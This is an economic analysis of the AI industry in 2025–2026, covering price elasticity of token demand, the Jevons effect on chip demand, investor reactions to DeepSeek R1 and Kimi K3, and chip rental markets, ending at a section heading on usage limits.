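The comparison between models in *State of AI* almost certainly doesn't show how changing one model's price would affect its use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and customers used it about 9,000 times as much. That doesn't imply that Alibaba could attract more customers to Qwen by raising its price. Better models tend to have higher prices and more users, which hides the effect of price in comparisons between models. *State of AI* does not try to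 establish cause and effect.

Adjusting for quality would solve only part of the problem. The sales of two equally good models with different prices show how customers choose between them, but not how much more AI they would buy if both became cheaper.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A customer gets nearly the same product from each host, so a difference in quality can't easily explain why the cheaper host sells more. Each of the paper's 32,539 observations covers one host's sales of one model on one day. Borri and colleagues later repeated the calculations with OpenRouter's own records, which are more detailed than the public web pages Demirer and colleagues had collected.

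| What the calculation allows for | Elasticity, Demirer and colleagues | Elasticity, Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Each model's demand on each date, and each host's lasting advantages | 1.11 | −0.28 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last row because it also allows for hosts that are both cheaper and better in some lasting way, but Borri and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. Their negative figure would mean that hosts sold more at higher prices, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error largely rules out an elasticity above about 0.4.

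Some hosts may raise their prices when they are busy, as DeepSeek does at peak hours, which would make high prices and high use occur together even if customers dislike paying more. The estimate of 1.11 also reflects some of the response of OpenRouter's software to price, as well as that of customers, because the software often chooses the host for the customer, partly on price.

Even if the elasticity of 1.11 were right, it would be too high for the market as a whole. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.11, its sales rise to about 112 million. If 9 million of the extra 12 million tokens came from the other hosts, the market grew by only 3 million. If all ten hosts cut their prices by 10%, they couldn't take these customers from one another, so each would gain only about 3 million, and the elasticity for the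 whole market would be about 0.3.

The 9 million figure is invented, but Demirer and colleagues also expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially below their estimates. They conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. The effect could be larger over several years, they note, because companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

### Other evidence on elasticity

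Zhang and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.7 when they compared model versions, controlling for capability, speed and other features. When they followed the same version before and after a price change, they found an elasticity of 0.36, with a margin of error that included zero.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for an event that had changed prices for reasons unrelated to demand. They considered DeepSeek's cheap releases around January 2025, but other developers barely changed their posted prices in response. When the researchers applied the same method to every eight-week period in their data, the result for the period after DeepSeek's releases was typical. The method was therefore measuring ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models, not customers' response to a sudden fall in price.

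Such low figures are doubtful on theoretical grounds for an individual lab, because a lab facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price and collect more revenue while serving fewer tokens. A profit-maximising lab would keep raising its price until the elasticity exceeded 1. In the standard formula, the profit-maximising margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity, so Anthropic's 85% gross margin would imply an elasticity of about 1.2.

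That is a rough upper limit on the elasticity of the whole market, because it includes customers who would switch to rivals if only Anthropic raised its price. The actual figure would be lower if Anthropic is underpricing to win customers. It would be higher if compute is so scarce that serving one customer means turning away another, because the true cost of serving a customer would then exceed its accounting cost.

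Ramp's data show that the heaviest spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Roytburg reports that the average price businesses paid per token fell by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic between August 1 and early September. If the heaviest spenders' prices fell by similar amounts, their token use per employee rose by between 15% and 45%, which implies another rough estimate of elasticity, 0.6 to 0.8.

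This isn't a clean test either. The average price fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, and some companies were steering employees away from frontier models at the same time. Token use would probably have grown somewhat even without price cuts.

Studies cited in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) estimated the elasticity of demand for Amazon's early cloud at 1.2 in 2013. More recent studies of rented computing mostly found elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94, with one estimate of about 0.5. AI may be more like the cloud in 2013, when many customers had not yet discovered what they could do with it, but none of these studies measured demand for AI.

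*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for AI inference will be elastic because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. This argument is plausible but theoretical. *State of AI* predicts that elasticity will increase as models become more similar in quality. That would mostly make customers quicker to switch providers, which could hurt the labs without enlarging the market.

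The short-run price elasticity of demand for the whole market seems most likely to be between about 0.3 and 0.9. Nobody has a good estimate for periods of several years, which matter more for the labs' compute contracts.

### Growth that has little to do with price

OpenRouter's growth doesn't contradict such a low elasticity, because most of it must have had causes other than lower prices. Borri and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, while traffic grew more than a thousandfold. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 10, which is implausibly high. During the same period, models became much more capable, programmers started using agents, and more developers joined OpenRouter.

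In the formula, these changes increase A, the part of demand that doesn't depend on price. In practice, they are harder to distinguish from price changes, because much of the fall in AI prices comes from better models at the same price. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year, mainly through new models rather than price cuts on old ones. A lab that doubles a model's usefulness without changing its price gives customers a better deal and loses no revenue on the tokens it already sells.

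But new models don't always enlarge the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some releases on OpenRouter mainly attracted new use, while others took it from existing models. In Fradkin's fuller study with Demirer, the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and hardly affected other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost about 15 cents per million tokens, became popular without immediately reducing the use of its rivals.

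Gemini's success is some evidence that a cheap model can create new demand. But total use was already growing so fast that most launches did not visibly change it. If other models lost customers slowly, that would be just as hard to see.

### When a customer moves most of its work

The labs face a harder problem when customers switch to cheaper models than when all prices fall together. Suppose a company pays a lab $100,000 a month for 10 billion tokens on a closed model, at $10 per million. It then moves 70% of its tokens to an open-weight model that costs $1.25 per million, one eighth as much.

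The company now pays the lab $30,000 and the open-weight model's host $8,750, for a total of $38,750, or about 39% of its old bill. If it keeps the same mix of models, its token use must grow to about 2.6 times the old level before it spends $100,000 again, and to about 3.3 times before the lab receives $100,000 again.

Even 3.3 times is optimistic for the lab. The closed model still costs $10 per million tokens, so work that wasn't worth doing at that price still isn't, and most of the new work will probably go to the cheap model. If all of it does, the company's token use must grow nearly sixfold before its total spending returns to its original level, and the lab still receives only $30,000.

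The lab does better if the two models work together, as they do at Telnyx, because the more work the cheap model does, the more planning and reviewing the expensive one does. But a company that wants to save money has good reason to use the expensive model as little as possible.

### From tokens to chips

Chipmakers and cloud companies can gain from cheap tokens even if the lab doesn't, because the host of an open-weight model needs chips too. How much they gain depends on how much of the customer's money each seller spends on chips and cloud services.

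Suppose the lab in the example spends 15% of its revenue on chips to serve customers and another 40% on chips for research, roughly as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. The open-weight model's host has a thin margin and does no research, so it spends 80% of its revenue on chips to serve customers. The table shows the monthly amounts before the switch, just after it, and once the company's token use has grown to 2.6 times its old level.

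| | Before | After the switch | After use grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the lab | $100,000 | $30,000 | $77,400 |
| Paid to the host | $0 | $8,750 | $22,600 |
| Chips to serve the company | $15,000 | $11,500 | $29,700 |
| Chips for the lab's research | $40,000 | $12,000 | $31,000 |
| All chips | $55,000 | $23,500 | $60,600 |

In the last column, the company spends as much on AI as it did before the switch. This buys about 10% more computing, even though the lab's revenue is still down 23%, because 80 cents of each dollar paid to the host goes to computing, compared with 55 cents at the lab. But right after the switch, total spending on chips is down 57%, mainly because the lab can afford much less research.

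The loss of research might take years to show up. A lab with long compute contracts has to keep paying for the chips, and investors may cover its losses for a while, as they do at OpenAI. The developer of the open-weight model also needs some chips for training. So chip demand would probably fall less at first than in the table, while the lab's finances would look worse.

Smaller models reduce chip demand more directly. In the example, the host needs about $1 of chips per million tokens. If a smaller model could do the same work with 20 cents of chips, serving the company after the switch would cost $5,900 a month instead of $11,500.

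The effect of a price cut on demand for chips therefore depends on why the lab made it. If a lab cuts its price by 80% by accepting a thinner margin, each token needs as much compute as before, so any increase in use adds to demand for chips. If it makes the same cut because its model needs 80% less compute per token, demand for chips rises only if customers use more than five times as many tokens, which requires an elasticity above 1.

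Luna's lower price came mostly from thinner margins, since OpenAI's reported efficiency gains would have cut serving costs by about 30%, far less than the price fell. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, customers would use 2.2 times as many tokens, OpenAI would need 57% more compute to serve them, and its revenue from the model would fall by 55%.

Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* similarly argues that demand for AI infrastructure can rise as token prices fall if demand for tokens is elastic. If prices fall because margins shrink, infrastructure demand can rise even when token demand is inelastic.

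Token counts can exaggerate the demand for chips, though. Borri and colleagues found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens read from a cache had risen to between 40% and 50% by April 2026, and a cached token needs much less computing than a new one. If an agent rereads its conversation twice as often, its token use can nearly double with only a small increase in computing.

Even if total computing grows, suppliers may not get the rents they counted on, because hosts usually can't pay as much for a chip as labs can. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds that finance neoclouds' data centres to be at risk if token prices don't keep up.

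### When the Jevons effect fails

People who think cheaper AI will increase the demand for chips often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons's example of British coal. More efficient steam engines used less coal for each job, but they also made steam power cheaper, so factories used much more of it.

Economists call the extra use a rebound. It usually cancels only some of the savings. Hull and Sattath explain that total consumption of the resource rises only when demand is elastic, which is the case Jevons described. The short-run estimates above imply that more efficient AI would cause a large rebound but still reduce the total need for compute, unless demand grew for other reasons.

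*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) discusses when the effect would fail for companies that use AI to evaluate things. Most of the conditions it lists also apply to other uses of AI. A company may have little more work for AI to do. If it already summarises every customer call, for example, a lower price won't give it more calls to summarise. Laws or professional rules may require a person to do the work, or managers may not trust the model enough to use it more.

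Another obstacle is that tokens may be only a small part of what a task costs. In the earlier bug-fixing example, one attempt with Fable 5.2 cost $3.20 in tokens, and an engineer spent $5 worth of time checking the result. If token prices fell by 80%, the total cost of an attempt would fall by only 31%, from $8.20 to $5.64.

Suppose demand for bug-fixing is quite elastic, with an elasticity of 1.5. The company would attempt about 75% more fixes but spend only a fifth as much on tokens for each, so its total spending on tokens would fall by 65%. The elasticity of its demand for tokens would be about 0.35, compared with 1.5 for fixes.

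This may best explain why demand seems inelastic in the short run, and it suggests how that could change. If software could check the fixes, tokens would make up nearly the whole cost, and an 80% fall in token prices would make each fix almost 80% cheaper. Token spending would then roughly double. The labs would benefit most from a Jevons effect in work that agents can do and check with little human help.

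### What followed DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is the most popular example of a Jevons effect in AI. Investors feared that such a cheap model would reduce the need for chips, but Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the four leading American labs' closed models grew nearly fortyfold, even though they lost much of their share.

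Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures are good evidence against the fear that one cheap model would make chip demand collapse. They are weaker evidence that low prices caused the boom, because many other things changed at the same time. For example, Taboga mentions the move to reasoning models and agents, which need more tokens for each task and would have increased chip demand even if prices had stayed the same.

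Nvidia's revenue reflects what its customers expect to need as well as what they need now. Cloud companies bought many of Nvidia's chips because the labs had promised to rent them for years. If the labs have promised too much, Nvidia's sales will probably look healthy until the cloud companies cut their orders.

R1 wasn't much of a test of lower prices at the labs either, because other developers hardly changed the posted prices of their existing models after DeepSeek's releases. The labs still sold many more tokens. Their price cuts since July 2026 are a harder test, because they now earn less on each token and need much more use to make up for it.

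So far, growth in demand has easily outweighed the price cuts. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, even though discounts and lower prices on new models reduced it by about $600 million. The company's revenue can keep growing without a Jevons effect as long as demand grows this fast for other reasons.

It needs revenue growth of roughly 30% a year to meet its later compute commitments. If its average price per token halves every year, demand would have to grow for reasons other than price at the rates shown in the table.

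| Elasticity | Effect of the lower price on revenue | Other growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | 84% |
| 0.7 | −19% | 60% |
| 1 | none | 30% |
| 1.2 | +15% | 13% |

At a price elasticity of 0.7, Anthropic's recent growth is more than enough to offset falling prices. But if demand growth from causes other than price cuts slowed to 20% a year, its revenue would shrink by about 3% a year, while the number of tokens it sold would nearly double each year.

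## How investors reacted to cheaper and rival models

Investors in chipmakers and cloud companies are betting on demand for AI over the next several years, which usage data can't show. When DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, investors mostly sold chip stocks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, they sold shares in rival Chinese labs much more heavily than shares in chipmakers. In both cases, there is little sign that investors expected an American lab to stop paying for its compute.

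### What a share price can show

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to earn over many years. If the price falls soon after a release and nothing else has happened, investors probably think the release will reduce those profits. The size of the fall doesn't show exactly what they expect. A 17% fall could mean they expect profits to be permanently 17% lower, or that they see a one in three chance of profits halving. They can also be wrong, as they seem to have been about chip demand after R1.

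Market prices react only to surprises. DeepSeek's V4 cost 87 cents per million output tokens, yet its release in April 2026 shocked markets less than R1's had, as Gordon reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026). K3 caused more alarm even though it cost $15. One reason may be that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese lab to come so close to the best American models for another six months.

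A share price rise caused by other news can easily look like a reaction to a model. Shares in Jiuan Medical, a Chinese company that owns about 4% of Moonshot, rose by the daily limit on four of the five trading days up to July 20, according to 凤凰网's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026). At least two of those rises came before Moonshot released its K3 model on the evening of July 16, and Jiuan had forecast on July 14 that its half-year profit would at least triple.

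Share prices also move a lot for no obvious reason. If a share typically moves 3% in a day, a 5% fall over two days is unremarkable, but a 17% fall in one day is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### The two releases compared

Taboga compared closing prices just before and just after investors reacted to each release. The window for R1, from Friday, January 24 to Monday, January 27, covers one trading day, and the window for K3, from July 15 to 17, covers two.

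| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip stocks | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| **American market** | | |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| **American technology companies** | | |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| **American labs (futures)** | | |
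| OpenAI | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | n/a | −1.8% |
| **Chinese AI developers** | | |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The overall American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 as after K3, but different companies suffered. Taboga thinks this is because investors learned different things from the two models. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply. If other labs could do the same, the world would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed, so investors sold shares in chipmakers. Moonshot made no such claim for K3, which cost only modestly less per task than the leading closed models. Investors learned that there was one more good supplier at existing prices, which was worst for other labs selling similar models.

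A comparison with the wider market supports him. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in January 2025, but only 1.5 points more in July 2026.

It is less clear that investors in January 2025 were calmly revising their estimates. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion of market value a week after DeepSeek released R1, but DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million training cost of the base model in December. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. R1's quality may have made the low training cost believable, but many investors may have sold because DeepSeek was suddenly getting so much attention.

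Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these price changes. Both came during an earnings season, and in July investors were also revaluing chip stocks and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He warns that the releases' effect could also have been larger than the falls, because good news at the same time could have hidden part of it.

Zhipu's 35% fall also seems to include a loss from before K3's release. The Hong Kong market had closed by the evening of July 16, so Zhipu's shareholders could not react until Friday. Gordon reports a fall of almost 30% that day. If that was the closing figure, Zhipu had already lost at least 7% on Thursday. The shares were already very volatile, and had risen by as much as 40% in a day in June, according to a headline from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A 35% fall is still very large, but less remarkable at Zhipu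 than it would be at Nvidia.

### Did K3 frighten chip investors too?

InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, blames the K3 sell-off in US chipmakers' shares on fears that cheap Chinese models would reduce the need for expensive computing power. This conflicts with Taboga's account, which places such fears mainly in January 2025.

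The timing supports Taboga's account. The chip index lost about 10% over the week but only 5.8% in his two-day window, so it must have fallen by 4% or 5% before Moonshot released anything. Gordon also writes that the sell-off was already under way. He reports that shares in TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, fell 7% on the Friday even though its quarterly operating profit had risen 77%.

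Investors also had more to lose in 2026. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data, who said the industry had "built a whole lot more" since R1, so a second shock could do more damage. If investors had drawn the same conclusion about chips as in January 2025, chip stocks would probably have fallen further than they did then.

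K3 wasn't an obvious threat to Nvidia. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, pointed out that the model is so large that it runs well only on Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Heavy use of K3 would therefore require a lot of hardware, and Moonshot soon ran short of hardware.

*Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4% the following Monday because investors expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on infrastructure. That seems inconsistent with a general fear of too little demand for computing. Some investors may have expected Chinese chips to handle more AI computing, although nobody outside Moonshot knew which chips it had used.

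Chip investors probably took K3 as somewhat bad news, since the chip index fell 2.7 points more than the Nasdaq 100. This July gap was smaller than the 6.1 points in January 2025, and it includes the effect of whatever was already pushing chip stocks down.

### Who keeps the profits?

Taboga argues that open-weight models move profits from one part of the AI industry to another instead of destroying them. Even when good models are free to download, companies can still charge for the tools, computing capacity and reliable service around them.

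Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi fit this argument well. Like Zhipu, they publish good open-weight models, but they also have large businesses selling other things. None of their share prices fell by more than 1.3%. Zhipu depends far more on its models, and K3 had just replaced Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index.

The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* puts K3's blended price at $2.30 per million tokens, more than twice the $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Goldman Sachs attributed the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead. A lab can evidently lose a third of its market value when a rival releases a better model, even if that model is more expensive.

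The American companies fit Taboga's argument less well. It implies that OpenAI and Anthropic should have done worse than Alphabet, because they depend much more on selling models. But Alphabet and Meta, which have plenty of other businesses, including huge advertising operations, fell by more than the futures on OpenAI and Anthropic. Taboga notes that Alphabet and Meta still fell far less than Zhipu.

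The futures prices may have distorted this result. Both labs were still private in July, so Taboga used contracts on their future share prices that traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. He cautions that few people may trade these contracts and that their prices aren't directly comparable with ordinary share prices.

His other main evidence is the history of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. In the 1990s, established software companies feared that it would wipe out their profits. It didn't, for four reasons:

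- Many customers lacked the engineers to run free software themselves and still wanted a finished product with support.
- Software companies added services such as security and managed databases, which customers couldn't get by downloading code.
- Free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, which greatly increased demand for other software.
- Some companies that had opposed open source began to profit from it. Microsoft, for example, now supports the free operating system Linux on its cloud.

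OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have already copied the last of these by publishing open-weight models of their own.

Taboga qualifies the comparison in two ways. First, volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software, whereas companies spend heavily to train open-weight models and publish them for strategic reasons. Second, open-source software badly hurt some companies. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own operating system, lost many customers to Linux on cheaper machines before Oracle bought it in 2010.

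The labs also differ from software companies in their costs, and this difference matters more for the labs' suppliers. A software company that lost half its customers could cut staff and keep operating, because it hadn't promised to rent hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Software companies also had decades to adapt, while Anthropic's heaviest compute payments fall before the end of 2030.

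Even if Taboga is right about the industry, the claim about a demand bottleneck could still be true. Profits that move from Anthropic to Alibaba or Microsoft stay in the industry, but Anthropic can't use them to cover its costs. He accepts part of this, writing that a lab that relies too heavily on selling access to models could see its margins shrink before it builds other strengths.

Anthropic's reaction to K3 suggests that a lab can sometimes recover quickly. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the index.

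### Other open-weight releases

Unlike R1 and K3, most open-weight releases cause no visible fall in share prices. To avoid picking only the dramatic cases, Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studies 47 major releases from late 2022 to 2025 (23 open-weight and 24 closed). He measures how markets moved from 15 business days before each release to 15 after.

His clearest result is that yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference is statistically strong and holds up in most of his checks, such as dropping individual releases or using shorter windows. The rise around open releases is less certain by itself, because in some tests randomly chosen dates produce similar rises fairly often.

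One possible explanation is that open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies borrow to do so. If so, investors expect open models to increase AI spending, the opposite of a demand bottleneck. But long-term yields also depend on inflation and growth. The gap between open and closed releases was 0.15 to 0.18 points for inflation-protected bonds and 0.27 to 0.30 for ordinary bonds, so around two fifths of the gap for ordinary bonds seems to reflect expected inflation.

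The windows are also very long for this purpose. Each covers 31 business days, and there are 47 of them in less than three years, so the average day falls into about two windows. Björkegren can separate the overlapping effects only by assuming that they add together. He also has to assume that labs choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves bond yields.

His results for shares are much weaker. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and the S&P 500 did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Including the 2025 releases shrinks the difference for the S&P 500 to about zero, and Google and Amazon then do slightly better around open releases. Many of these differences could be due to chance. Investors therefore don't seem to sell American technology shares whenever a lab publishes a good free model.

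Björkegren agrees with Taboga that it matters little whether a developer is Chinese, but they differ on the importance of a model's quality. Taboga explains the reactions to R1 and K3 partly by how close both models were to the best available, while Björkegren finds that bond yields respond about equally to strong and weak models. Both could be right, since Taboga's finding concerns share prices after two extreme cases and Björkegren's concerns bonds.

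Each week, Borri and colleagues measured how closely every American company's share price had followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. From March 2024 to March 2026, shares in the 20% of companies that followed it most closely returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than shares in the 20% that followed it least. The gap was 0.52 points when they counted only the use of closed models, and 0.23 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted only the use of open-weight models.

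This could mean that investors expect closed models to generate more profit, which would be good news for the labs. But the two estimates have such wide margins of error that the difference could easily be due to chance, unless the two groups of shares moved closely together.

The study also contains little evidence about suppliers. The companies whose shares followed AI use most closely include the travel site Expedia, while the chipmaker AMD is among those whose shares tended to move the other way. Borri and colleagues found that the companies most exposed to AI use did better after releases by five leading developers, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Meta, published open-weight models. The result therefore can't separate the effects of open and closed models, and the share data end before K3.

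### Did investors expect the labs to stop paying?

Microsoft's shares are the best available test of whether K3 made investors doubt the labs' contracts. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026. If investors had thought K3 made OpenAI much less likely to pay, Microsoft's shares should have fallen more than most companies' shares. They fell 0.5%, a third as much as the S&P 500.

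Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could explain even that small loss. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1 trillion and Microsoft $3 trillion. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft about $12.5 billion, or 0.4% of its own value. Fear about unpaid bills would then explain almost none of the loss. But cheaper models could also help Microsoft, which buys a lot of AI for its own products, and that benefit may have offset some of the fear's effect on Microsoft's value.

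SoftBank's share price is evidence for the opposite view. Investors often treat the Japanese company's shares as a substitute for OpenAI shares, and Gordon reports that they fell 9.0% on the Friday. But SoftBank also controls the chip designer Arm, so the general fall in chip stocks probably explains part of the loss.

Estimates of how much value the labs lost vary widely. Tony Sycamore of the trading company IG said that OpenAI and Anthropic had together lost $314 billion in estimated value by July 20. Even if each lab had been worth $1.25 trillion, the falls in Taboga's table would come to only about $85 billion. Sycamore may have used a longer period or different prices, but either way investors still valued both labs very highly.

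Investors therefore seem to have viewed R1 mainly as a threat to suppliers, and K3 mainly as a threat to labs that sell similar models. Lenders became more cautious that autumn, but apparently for other reasons.

Investors' reaction to the next surprisingly cheap model will be easier to interpret, because Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November. If Anthropic's shares and those of Broadcom, its guarantor, fall sharply while other chip stocks hold steady, investors probably fear that Anthropic won't be able to pay its bills. If only Anthropic's shares fall, investors probably expect it to earn less but still pay them.

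## Whether customers or capacity limit growth now

Chip rents measure compute scarcity more directly than share prices, which reflect what investors expect. Compute was still scarce in early December 2026, when renting one of Nvidia's main AI chips cost 20–40% more than three months earlier. But rents had fallen from their autumn peaks, and some AI companies were trying to rent out chips they didn't need.

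### What each case predicts

Customers limit growth when companies own more chips than they have paying work for, and capacity limits it when there is more paying work than the chips can do.

| Sign | Customers are the limit | Capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Fall | Rise or stay high |
| Chips in data centres | Many sit idle | Nearly all are busy |
| Usage limits on AI products | Loosen | Tighten |
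| A data centre opens late | Customers hardly notice | The cloud company loses sales |
| Cloud companies | Look for customers | Turn customers away |
| Labs | Hand back capacity | Rent more, even at high prices |

No single sign shows whether customers or capacity limit growth. Rents can fall even while demand grows, because chipmakers deliver more chips, and a lab may return old chips because it has newer ones. A server may be unsold because there is no building with enough electricity to run it, in which case capacity is still the limit.

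### Chip rents

Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives two measures of the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B200, a chip from its current Blackwell generation. The trading platform Ornn put the price at $8.92 in early December, up 40% from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise of 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62.

Even old chips became more expensive to rent. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that rent for the H100, which dates from 2022, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September. Companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were apparently renting H100s instead. The investor Michael Burry had argued that big technology companies overstate their profits by overestimating how long their chips will stay useful. So far, rents suggest he was too pessimistic, which is reassuring for lenders who hold chips as collateral.

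A cloud company can recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Nine months of rent at Ornn's price comes to about $59,000 if customers use the chip around the clock. At SemiAnalysis's price, earning that much would take a year, or two years if the chip sat idle half the time.

Rents started to fall in the autumn. Parekh reports that by late November Ornn's price for the newer B300 had dropped 24% since mid-October. The H200 had lost 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already pay. SemiAnalysis told clients on November 24 that it saw signs of a broader cooldown. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11% that day, and Anthropic closed below its IPO price, although news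 about Nvidia's chief executive was also moving technology shares.

The fall is small compared with the rise before it. After a 16% price drop, the H200 still rented for about $6.53, compared with $4.56 in early September.

Extra supply also caused part of the fall. New American rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which frees those chips for other customers. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that prices dipped once when the rules took effect. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated that perhaps a gigawatt of capacity would return to the market, which he thought too little to cause a glut. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, a gigawatt is about 6–8% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's. These people all earn money from the compute market, so they have some reason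 to sound calm.

Elon Musk gave another explanation, reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has a commercial interest because he sells both, but the claim is plausible. Labs need large clusters for training, and a customer who needs only a few hundred chips has many more sellers to choose from.

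Measurements of H100 rental prices are rough. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That 29% gap is larger than most of the price changes people are arguing about.

### Why tokens got cheaper while chips got dearer

Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. According to Parekh, B200 rents have risen 48% since late August, and Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49%.

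Scarce compute would usually make products more expensive, but the labs had wide margins, and competition forced them to give some of those up. Companies that host open-weight models have much thinner margins, so higher rents hurt them more. In the earlier example, a host paid $3 an hour for a chip and produced tokens at 42 cents per million. If its rent rose 40%, its cost would rise to 58 cents, and it would probably have to raise its prices. DeepSeek's price rise in September fits this pattern.

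A shortage of compute therefore protects the labs somewhat from cheaper models. If rents fell sharply, the labs would save money on new capacity, but so would every competing host, and the labs would still owe the rents in their long contracts.

### Idle chips and returned leases

Cloud companies rarely publish how many of their AI chips are in use, so the evidence on idle chips is mostly anecdotal. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. Brokers also said some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

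A start-up that sublets isn't necessarily in distress, since one that signed a lease at September's prices could have made a good profit by subletting in December. Unsold servers are more worrying, but 中财网 warns that chipmakers may soon deliver chips faster than data centres can install them. The chips would then pile up in warehouses even if customers were waiting for computing power.

Anthropic is the most important company reported to be handing chips back. SemiAnalysis expects it not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX has begun offering to others at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the market price. The chips would cost about $180 million a month at SpaceX's price and $240 million at the market price, or 6–8% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December.

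Anthropic's executives told analysts that its deal to rent compute from SpaceX wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very likely rent much more, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk also said that Google, which pays SpaceX $920 million a month, wanted more capacity.

Anthropic's short-term compute is expensive, so it would make sense to give up the oldest chips as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, and its total use of compute could still be rising when it does. The end of the whole SpaceX deal would be a much bigger test. If SpaceX then had to halve rents to fill its data centres, that would be good evidence of a surplus.

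### Usage limits, delays and unmet demand

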